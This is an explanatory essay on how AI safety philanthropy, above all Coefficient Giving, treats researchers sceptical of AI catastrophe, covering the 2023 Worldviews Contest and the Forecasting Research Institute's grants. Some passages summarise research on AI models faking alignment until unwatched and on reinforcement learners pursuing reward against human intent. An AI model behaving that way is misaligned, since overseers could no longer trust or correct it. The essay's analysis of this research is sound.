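# Whether AI safety funders and employers support researchers who doubt AI doom

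## Who pays for AI safety research, and what is in dispute

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Much of it is engineering, such as developing tests for dangerous abilities, training methods that make models follow human intentions, and tools for catching a model that deceives its operators. Some researchers also try to estimate how large the danger is. Many people in the field think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They often express the risk as a p(doom), a personal probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, though people use the term for different events and different dates.

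AI companies pay for safety work on their own models, and several governments run AI safety institutes. Independent research depends mostly on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology and take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. These donors therefore pay for much of the research that bears on whether their fears are justified. Many of them and their advisers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The donors say they fund people who disagree with them. Critics reply that a researcher with so few possible donors has good reason to agree with the donors or keep quiet.

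Critics object to the field's culture as well as its funding. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to a small circle of organisations with close ties to major donors, and cite an earlier complaint by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They also point out that nobody can yet study some of the feared harms, because they lie in the future. AI safety funders get much less feedback than global health funders, who can count deaths averted, so they have to rely on their own judgement about who is right.

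### The funders and their shares

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger.

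Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who fears AI catastrophe, finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, entered the field in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in about July 2026, gives these estimates for the larger funders.

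| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| All eleven funders in the bulletin | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |
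| Coefficient Giving's share of that total | about 73% | about 56% |

The numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice, for instance when one funder gives through another. The percentages are shares of what eleven philanthropic funders give, so they exclude the companies' own spending, government money and ordinary university grants. Much of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share comes from the arrival of one funder with a broad remit, the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be about 65%.

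A wider count of funding gives a lower share. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025), Coefficient Giving staff put climate philanthropy in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about twenty times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a field of $450–750 million in 2024, before Coefficient Giving doubled its own spending, so the estimate probably includes donors whom the bulletin omits. The staff still call Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and hope that other donors will correct the staff's blind spots. For example, the staff were slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, while a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of it.

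Funding looks less concentrated when measured by the number of grants. The bulletin lists 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 234 by Manifund, an open platform on which individual grantmakers act independently. SFF made 89. Manifund's grants came to only $6 million, however. A sceptic can ask several funders for $25,000 to write a paper, but very few could support an institute with twenty staff, and those few overlap. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new fund that opened to applications in 2026, draws its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants.

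There are also few AI safety grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work.

### How a grant passes from idea to payment

Coefficient Giving recommends grants, and donors pay them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from its AI staff, describes three ways a grant begins: someone sends in a proposal, often in answer to a published request; an existing grantee comes up for renewal; or the staff decide that the field lacks some project, recruit a founder and help that person start it. The staff had been moving towards the third method as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, and had closed one request for proposals to free up time. Researchers who doubt AI doom can bring their own premises to an open call, but a project designed by the funder will usually start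 from the funder's premises.

A grantmaker then investigates. Under rules that Coefficient Giving introduced in 2026, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to Good Ventures or to another donor it advises. It advises more than twenty other donors on AI. Good Ventures declines to fund some kinds of work, including that of certain conservative policy groups, and the staff may then offer the project elsewhere.

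For years outsiders ignored the distinction between recommending a grant and paying for it, because Good Ventures accepted nearly every recommendation. In November 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that this had changed and that people should stop saying "OP is funding X". Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, agreed about the wording. But he said Habryka was wrong to attribute 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced to Good Ventures, particularly for his own team. A later figure suggests a lower share, at least across all causes. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, when its total giving was around $1 billion.

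Either the staff or the donor can therefore turn down a proposal, and they may not tolerate dissent equally. Habryka's "honest best guess" was that Open Philanthropy's staff worked happily with their critics, but that a group could well lose its grant for publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz. This is one observer's guess, and it concerns critics of a donor, who may have no doubts about AI risk.

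SFF takes applications in rounds and brings in temporary evaluators, who spend a month or two looking into the applicants and then recommend how to divide the money. Muehlhauser remarked that practically all of its grants respond to applications. Sceptics can therefore apply, but Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits, off-switches and certification for data centres, and somebody who thinks AI is harmless would struggle to fit a project to those. Some individual grantmakers fund an even narrower range of work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* says that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at anything like current levels of understanding, and describes a strategy of funding only work that might delay or prevent it.

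### The new money of 2026

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the organisation had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Individual grants have grown too. The organisation approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that resist it, and renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and whose staff include some well-known doubters.

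Grantmaking has become faster as grants have grown. An initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was approved twelve days after the first conversation. Fast decisions by two people could help researchers who doubt AI doom, since they would have fewer people to persuade, but the decision also depends more on the views of whichever grantmaker handles the proposal.

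The same post launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with awards from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI". This rule tests a proposal's topic, so a founder who thought the risk tiny could pass it with a plan to measure the risk better. But the call is for people who want to reduce the risk, and few who think it negligible would spend years on that.

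The OpenAI Foundation funds a wider range of work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described more than $130 million in grants nearing completion for work on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation expects to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. It could support researchers who find AI takeover far-fetched but worry about how chatbots affect teenagers, although its wealth depends on the value of an AI company.

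Much larger sums may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the founders may withdraw their pledge and that a scheme matches employees' gifts at up to three to one. How much of this money will reach AI safety is unknown. Charities in global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Berger's widely repeated figure of about $40 billion a year covers every cause, and it rests on another analyst's model of giving from both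 Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes.

More donors ought to reduce dependence on any one of them, but Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, a hostile account, predicts that the newly rich will turn to the same small group of advisers, with Coefficient Giving and Longview at its centre. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the AI companies' own staff, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a collapse in AI shares would shrink funding for research on AI risk just when people who had expected slow progress would look right.

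### Four kinds of doubter

"Doubter" here means someone who rejects or heavily discounts the case for AI catastrophe. People do this in different ways, and how a funder treats one kind of doubter is poor evidence of how it treats another.

Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe but give it a low probability, and they may not disagree with the funders. Berger told Smith that his organisation first took up AI because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This is an argument from expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a researcher who says 1% can support the same grants as one who says 50%. The argument weakens as the probability falls, and a researcher who puts it at one in a million, or who thinks no grant could change the odds, does challenge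 the case for spending.

Others expect AI to develop slowly or gradually. This view is separate from the size of the risk, since a person can expect powerful AI in forty years and still expect it to end badly. But it does weaken the case for hurrying. In its September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving gave shorter timelines as a main reason for its faster and larger grants, though it added that most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer. The view is harder to defend in 2026 than it was two years earlier, because AI has moved faster than most of these doubters forecast.

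People who hold a third position dismiss the idea that AI systems will seize control but take other harms seriously, such as discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs or the concentration of power in a few companies. AI ethics researchers work on many of these problems. Campos and Schiff treat these researchers as a community distinct from AI safety, and the field has its own funders. Humanity AI (2026), for example, opened a $10 million call in September for community projects on education, work and culture. An AI safety funder that turns such work down may simply regard it as another field. The boundary is blurred, however, because Muehlhauser named concentration of power among the dangers his organisation was weighing against loss of control.

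Finally, accelerationists want AI sped up, usually because they expect great benefits and regard the fears as an obstacle. They disagree with the funders about what should happen as well as what will. The gap is narrower than it may appear, since Muehlhauser described himself and his colleagues as "big fans of technological progress" in general, with superhuman AI among a few exceptions. But no charity has to fund work against its own purpose, and refusing to do so would show little about its openness to contrary evidence. Accelerationists can also seek money elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences funds some safety research but puts more of its AI money into beneficial uses and into advancing what AI can do.

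### Three claims about how funders treat them

People who complain about donor influence often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One disputed claim is that funders refuse to support researchers who doubt AI doom. If this means they always refuse, a single grant to a known doubter disproves it. The weaker claim, that funders refuse doubters more often than other applicants, is much harder to check. Checking it requires knowing who applied, and funders publish their grants but seldom their refusals.

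Another claim is that sceptics need a stronger record or a better proposal than other researchers to get the same money. A list of successful sceptics cannot settle this, since all of them may have been exceptional. The claim could also be true without any ill will from funders. Replying to readers of the May 2026 recruitment post, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations are still short of money: they want a broader mix of donors, Coefficient Giving's staff have no time to look at them again, or their next project is useful but falls below the return that Coefficient Giving demands. Grantmakers' beliefs can affect that last judgement, because the return is a reduction in catastrophic risk, and estimating it requires a view of how large the risk is and where it comes from. A grantmaker who thinks AI takeover is likely will place a low value on a study that presumes it impossible.

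The remaining claim is that researchers hide their doubts because they expect a penalty. This chilling effect can exist even if no funder would punish anyone. Generous grants to open sceptics do not refute it, because grant records do not identify sceptics who keep quiet. Testimony and anonymous surveys are better evidence, though testimony comes from people who chose to speak.

The best-known reply from a funder bears on all three. On 14 November 2024, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way" about basic premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including whether AI poses risks on that scale at all. He added that it declined most of what it saw, for many reasons, that people could not infer the reason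 from a refusal alone, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

If the numbers are roughly right, this is strong evidence against a ban on doubters. But Muehlhauser is an interested party, and he linked to one example rather than providing a list. The "hundreds" includes everyone who disputed any fundamental premise, in biosecurity as well as AI, so far fewer may have doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Muehlhauser is not a doubter himself. In a later comment, he said his "inside view" (his opinion before allowing for what other people think) was that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He called his overall view more agnostic.

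Given his remark about refusals, an outsider cannot infer bias when a sceptic goes unfunded, since the likelier explanation may be a full queue or a weak plan. But the sceptic cannot rule out bias, and a researcher deciding whether to publish an awkward result has to guess how funders will react. One funder supplies more than half of the money in the bulletin's count, so even a small suspected risk of offending it may make that researcher cautious.

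## The 2023 contest that paid for arguments against the funder's view

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's minds about AI. This is one of the best-documented cases of a funder paying for disagreement, because the staff published their own estimates of the risk beforehand and the winning essays afterwards. The contest replaced a much larger one whose sponsor collapsed before paying anyone.

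### The Future Fund's abandoned prize

In September 2022, the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that it was "really possible" that their whole concern with AI was a "misguided sideshow". If so, they wanted to find out quickly, before they wasted hundreds of millions of dollars.

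The fund estimated a 15% probability that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of its potential. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at no more than human cost. Anyone whose published analysis moved the estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Sceptics needed a smaller change in the odds, since going from 15% to 3% divides them by about six, while going from 15% to 75% multiplies them by seventeen. The fund offered similar sums for moving its 20% probability that AGI would arrive by 2043.

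The fund also arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, to check its decisions by reviewing some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the large prizes, the entrant would still get at least $200,000. Beckstead and colleagues explained that entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field would admit to a mistake.

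Within months FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff had resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and advised entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy. Several people had already published essays with the prize in mind. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on why AI will change the world without taking it over. It is unknown whether the fund would have paid $1.5 million for a convincing argument that its fears were misplaced.

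### How Open Philanthropy ran its contest

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked entrants to address either how likely AGI is by 1 January 2043 or, if AGI arrives by 2070, how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. They accepted anything first published since the day the Future Fund announced its own prize, so that people who had written for that prize before it fell through could compete. There were two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000.

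The judges came from both the global health and the long-term future sides of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't write for a particular judge's known beliefs, but it disclosed the range of their opinions. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for the probability of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for the probability of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070. An entrant who argued for a 5% chance of catastrophe would therefore have agreed with at least one judge.

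Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and judged them in three rounds. According to its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, one or two judges first checked, without seeing the authors' names, that each essay was a serious attempt. Up to four judges then picked at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. They scored each essay from 0 to 10 on how much it changed their beliefs about the date or danger of AGI, which counted for 67%, and on how much it clarified the concepts involved, which counted for 33%. Neither criterion favoured sceptics, since an essay could also win by persuading the judges to worry more.

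Some of the rules were less welcoming to outsiders. To pass the first round, an essay had to show that its author had read the relevant academic literature and engaged with it critically. Open Philanthropy could also disqualify an entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of the organisation or its staff. Prize rules often include such a clause, and it did not stop the winners from attacking the funder's assumptions. But it gave entrants a reason to soften any argument that the staff had fooled themselves or had hired only people who agreed with them.

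### The winning essays

Five of the six winning essays were about the danger and one was about the date. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won a first prize for *AGI and the EMH*, which uses interest rates to infer when investors expect AGI. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known.) They began with a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

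r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. AGI that makes everyone rich would raise g, and AGI that might kill everyone would raise ρ. In both cases people have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay higher interest. With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.01, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. Yet the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The authors concluded that either AGI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

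This essay supports people who expect AI to develop slowly, but it has almost no bearing on how dangerous AGI would be. When Chow and colleagues raised the probability of a hostile outcome in their model from 0 to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. One critic replied that investors who expect AGI soon cannot benefit from the bet, because by the time it pays out they will be dead or too rich to care. After nearly four more years of fast progress, the low market rates are harder to read as a sound forecast.

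Three other winners each argued against one route to catastrophe. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, won the other first prize. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead in many areas at once and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often cite human history, because human abilities grew suddenly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope argued that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal in a lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Culture changed this for humans by letting each generation teach the next. A human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion learning steps per generation, while evolution makes one, so even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers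 have no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. Pope still thought AI might improve very fast, for instance once AIs contributed more to AI research than people did, but expected existing alignment methods to keep working.

Wheaton won a second prize for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Deceptive alignment means that a model with the wrong goals realises it is in training and behaves well until its overseers stop watching. Wheaton wrote that to do this, a model must have goals, care about what happens beyond the current training episode, understand what its trainers want, and be aware of its own situation. Wheaton argued that the order in which it acquires these is crucial, because a model that has read much of the internet already has some grasp of instructions and ethics before anyone trains it to pursue goals. The simplest change training can make is then to make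 the model pursue what its trainers want, and it has no reason to develop a secret goal. Wheaton left out models that manipulate people simply to get more reward, and said elsewhere that these were a much more plausible danger.

Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* won a third prize. It argues that an AI trained only to imitate humans would be imitating them very badly if it took over the world and killed everyone, since no human has ever done so, and that an advanced imitator should imitate well. Most of the essay answers six objections to this argument. But Cohen was not reassuring about AI in general, and wrote that a system trained by reinforcement learning may understand us perfectly well and still choose whatever earns the most reward. For such systems, Cohen therefore rejected the familiar sceptical argument that an AI clever enough to take over would also understand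 what we want. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later described all of the most advanced language models as reinforcement learners of a kind, and warned that a common method of keeping them close to trusted behaviour can fail. Cohen is better described as someone who wants to know which designs are dangerous than as a doubter of AI doom.

The remaining two winners estimated the overall risk. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), which won a second prize, collects past events that AGI might resemble, such as the spread of humans among other species, earlier threatening inventions, and defects in consumer products. Different ways of combining these cases give a probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The cases also suggest that AGI would end up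 controlling about 16–26% of the world's resources on average. Freitas-Groff regarded these figures as a starting point and said they gave a "non-speculative case for concern". In a later comment he said that his own probabilities were higher, and that the exercise had made AI seem more important to him but extinction less likely.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates first wrote for the Future Fund, won a third prize. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people about each of six steps that would have to happen for AI to escape control and cause a catastrophe. Asked directly for the overall risk, they gave an average of 23%, but Bates's best estimate from their answers about the six steps was 1.6%.

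The gap comes from the way Bates handled uncertainty. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 25%, but in three of the four possible combinations the risk is 9% or lower. We would then probably be living in a fairly safe world, with some chance that we are in a very dangerous one. Readers objected that Bates's headline figure used a kind of average that gives great weight to low answers, and that an ordinary average of the same results would be 9.7%. They also questioned Bates's assumption that the steps were independent. The choice of average matters to a funder that multiplies probabilities by the size of the harm, because it should use the ordinary average, which is 25% in the two-step example. Bates did not recommend spending less, but advised funders to put more money into finding out whether we live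 in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and said that most work that had been worth funding before still would be.

So the winners included one argument for expecting AGI later and five for discounting some or all of the danger. The other two kinds of doubter won nothing, and their arguments mostly fell outside the contest's questions. An essay on discrimination or surveillance would have been off topic unless it related to AGI, and so would an essay arguing that AI development should go faster.

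### How far the essays moved the judges

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and sometimes admired an entry for arguing clearly towards a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft added that a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners, and that researchers should not treat the list as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

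When a reader asked how the contest had changed the organisation's views, Schukraft replied that its staff held a variety of opinions and that even the judges had not found the essays "collectively moving our views a ton". He said the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than the staff. That differs slightly from the published criteria, which rewarded a change of belief in either direction. If the judges were looking for sceptics, doubters had an advantage.

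The small effect on the judges is consistent with the contest's rules, which required six of the 135 entries to win even if none was very persuasive. The Future Fund, by contrast, had planned to pay its largest prizes only if it changed its mind. Readers asked whether the judges' estimates had moved from the ranges published in March, but Schukraft's announcement gave no new figures.

Several readers thought the contest gave doubters too much credit, whereas critics of the funder would expect it to give them too little. One was upset that Open Philanthropy appeared to be playing down the danger just as it became urgent. Another thought some of the winning arguments were weak and feared that people would defer to them because of the funder's prestige. At least two people published long rebuttals of Pope's essay. A contest of ideas should produce rebuttals, but the complaint about urgency suggests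 that doubters may face disapproval from colleagues even when the funder is paying.

### Whether outsiders should have judged

Two days after Schukraft and Favaloro announced the contest, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in general had "quite strong and niche views" about AI, and that the result would be more credible if the judges represented the wider field. He thought that like-minded people judging essays about their own beliefs would mostly confirm those beliefs. He argued that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with senior researchers. It would also allow at least six months for original work, where this contest allowed less than three, and would not discourage papers of normal academic length.

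Schukraft answered that the organisation had considered outside judges but decided against them, because the contest was meant to change its own staff's thinking and an outsider could not easily represent their point of view. He shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as the staff, and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. A commenter called Larks also defended using staff judges, arguing that if a social conservative joined the panel, someone might win with arguments that appealed to her but did not persuade Open Philanthropy, and the organisation would have learned nothing.

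Thorstad replied that an argument Open Philanthropy finds compelling may differ from one that is compelling. David Mathers, another commenter, suggested that the funder could commit to acting on the judgement of a more varied group, which would make its own opinion less important. Larks's answer works if the money is meant to inform the people who will make the next grants, unless those people share a blind spot, in which case they will give low marks to the essay that points it out.

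Under the plan by Beckstead and colleagues, the funder would have judged the essays for its own purposes, while an independent panel of superforecasters could have rewarded an argument that the funder was unable or unwilling to accept. Open Philanthropy's contest had no independent panel. Its winners also wrote in a style that Open Philanthropy's staff knew well, giving explicit probabilities and replying in detail to authors the staff had read. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about how the funder treats sceptics from other traditions.

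### What the prize money could buy

The contest makes it hard to argue that the largest funder refused on principle to pay people who disagreed with it. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the $225,000 award for August of that year, so the money came from the main donor that sceptics are supposedly afraid to offend. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for what Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

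But a prize doesn't support a researcher as well as a salary does. Entrants worked at their own expense before knowing whether they would win, and 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. The prize money averaged about $1,700 per entry. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish each received less than $17,000 because the rules divided a team's prize evenly. A researcher with a secure job or some free evenings could take that risk. Someone deciding whether to spend five years as a professional sceptic would need to know whether a funder would renew a grant after an unwelcome result, which the contest could not show.

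The prizes were also tiny compared with the funder's AI safety spending, which was about 750 times as large in 2024 and has grown since. The organisation may have considered the essays and still spent more, because by the expected-value argument even the lowest of the judges' estimates would justify a large programme. The staff have since moved towards shorter timelines, the opposite of what the interest-rate essay recommended. A contest essay could have reduced the budget only by persuading them that the risk was negligible or that grants could do nothing about it, and none of the winning essays argued for either.

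Two winners show no sign of having been penalised in their later careers for arguing the sceptical side. By September 2025 Halperin was an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia, and discussed the interest-rate argument on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025). The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so at least one organisation alarmed about AI gave the argument another hearing. Cohen entered the contest from Oxford. A revised version of the essay, written with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind and published in *AI Magazine* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), gives Cohen's address as the University of California, Berkeley. But universities choose staff for many reasons, and Cohen's other work warns of serious danger, so an academic post for either of them is weak evidence about whether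 an AI safety organisation would hire someone who thought its main fear mistaken.

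## The Forecasting Research Institute: paying for low estimates of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offers better evidence than the contest did about how a funder responds to an unwelcome result. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified superforecasters, founded it with Josh Rosenberg and others to study how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. In 2022, Tetlock's team ran a tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 at well under 1%. Open Philanthropy has since recommended about $18 million for the institute.

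### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on one of these threats or on existential risk in general. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast well over a year or two have distinctive views about the rest of the century.

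Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, said they would also write explanations meant to persuade others. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and forecast well.

But nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster for being right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had discussed this problem a few months earlier, and the tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to follow the evidence, each person has a reason to follow it too. However, the method also rewards forecasters for repeating a mistake that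 the whole group shares.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) summarised the results. In the table, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI come from the AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
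| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war. Few people, even among the most active, changed their minds in four months of discussion.

Neither set of medians is very reliable. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts probably worried about AI more than others in their fields did. Readers of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, and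 gave them examples of rare events, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed than the public, but agreed that the size of the effect was surprising.

The organisers asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters agreed with Open Philanthropy on that question, although their estimates of the danger were far lower than its staff's.

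### Grants before and after the result

Schukraft wrote that Open Philanthropy had provided no funding specifically for the tournament. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for it. But Open Philanthropy had already supported people who ran it. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* (2022) mentions that Open Philanthropy supported Tetlock's planning work for the institute in October 2021, eight months before the tournament began. In December 2022, less than two months after the last forecasts came in, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for FRI over three years.

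Open Philanthropy made the December grant before FRI published its report in July 2023, so the grant was not a response to the published findings, though Open Philanthropy's staff may have heard about them informally. It awarded the $75,000 prize, alongside those in its Worldviews Contest, in direct response to the report, even though its staff disagreed with the report's most prominent numbers. But the prize was only about 1% of the size of the earlier grant, and FRI's later grants are better evidence of how Open Philanthropy treated it.

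| Grant to FRI | Amount | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Science of forecasting, December 2022 (three years) | $6,305,675 | Global catastrophic risks |
| Debate between AI sceptics and worried experts, 2023 | $150,000 | AI risk |
| Prize for the tournament report, 2023 | $75,000 | Global catastrophic risks |
| Test of forecasting by language models | $100,000 | AI risk |
| Forecasts about "tripwire" evaluations | $358,850 | AI risk |
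| Panel of AI experts (two years) | $1,071,000 | AI risk |
| General support, February 2025 (three years) | $10,080,000 | Forecasting |

Open Philanthropy also recommended $60,000 for an analysis of accuracy in large forecasting competitions. Some of the smaller grants had little to do with the dispute over AI doom. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* covers a project with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to measure how well language models forecast. Its *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations* describes the tripwire project, which dealt with tests that would show when an AI had become dangerous enough to require a response. Open Philanthropy also paid FRI to collect repeated forecasts of AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects from the expert panel.

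The February 2025 award is the most relevant to whether funders renew their support, because by then FRI had published the tournament results and a second study in which sceptics gave even lower estimates. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025), the new money was partly for research on how to forecast existential risks and how large they are, the same work that had produced the unwelcome estimates. FRI's core support rose from about $2.1 million a year to $3.4 million.

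FRI also published an unflattering explanation of why the two sides had failed to agree, showing no apparent fear of offending its main funder. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when their forecasts won't be tested for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

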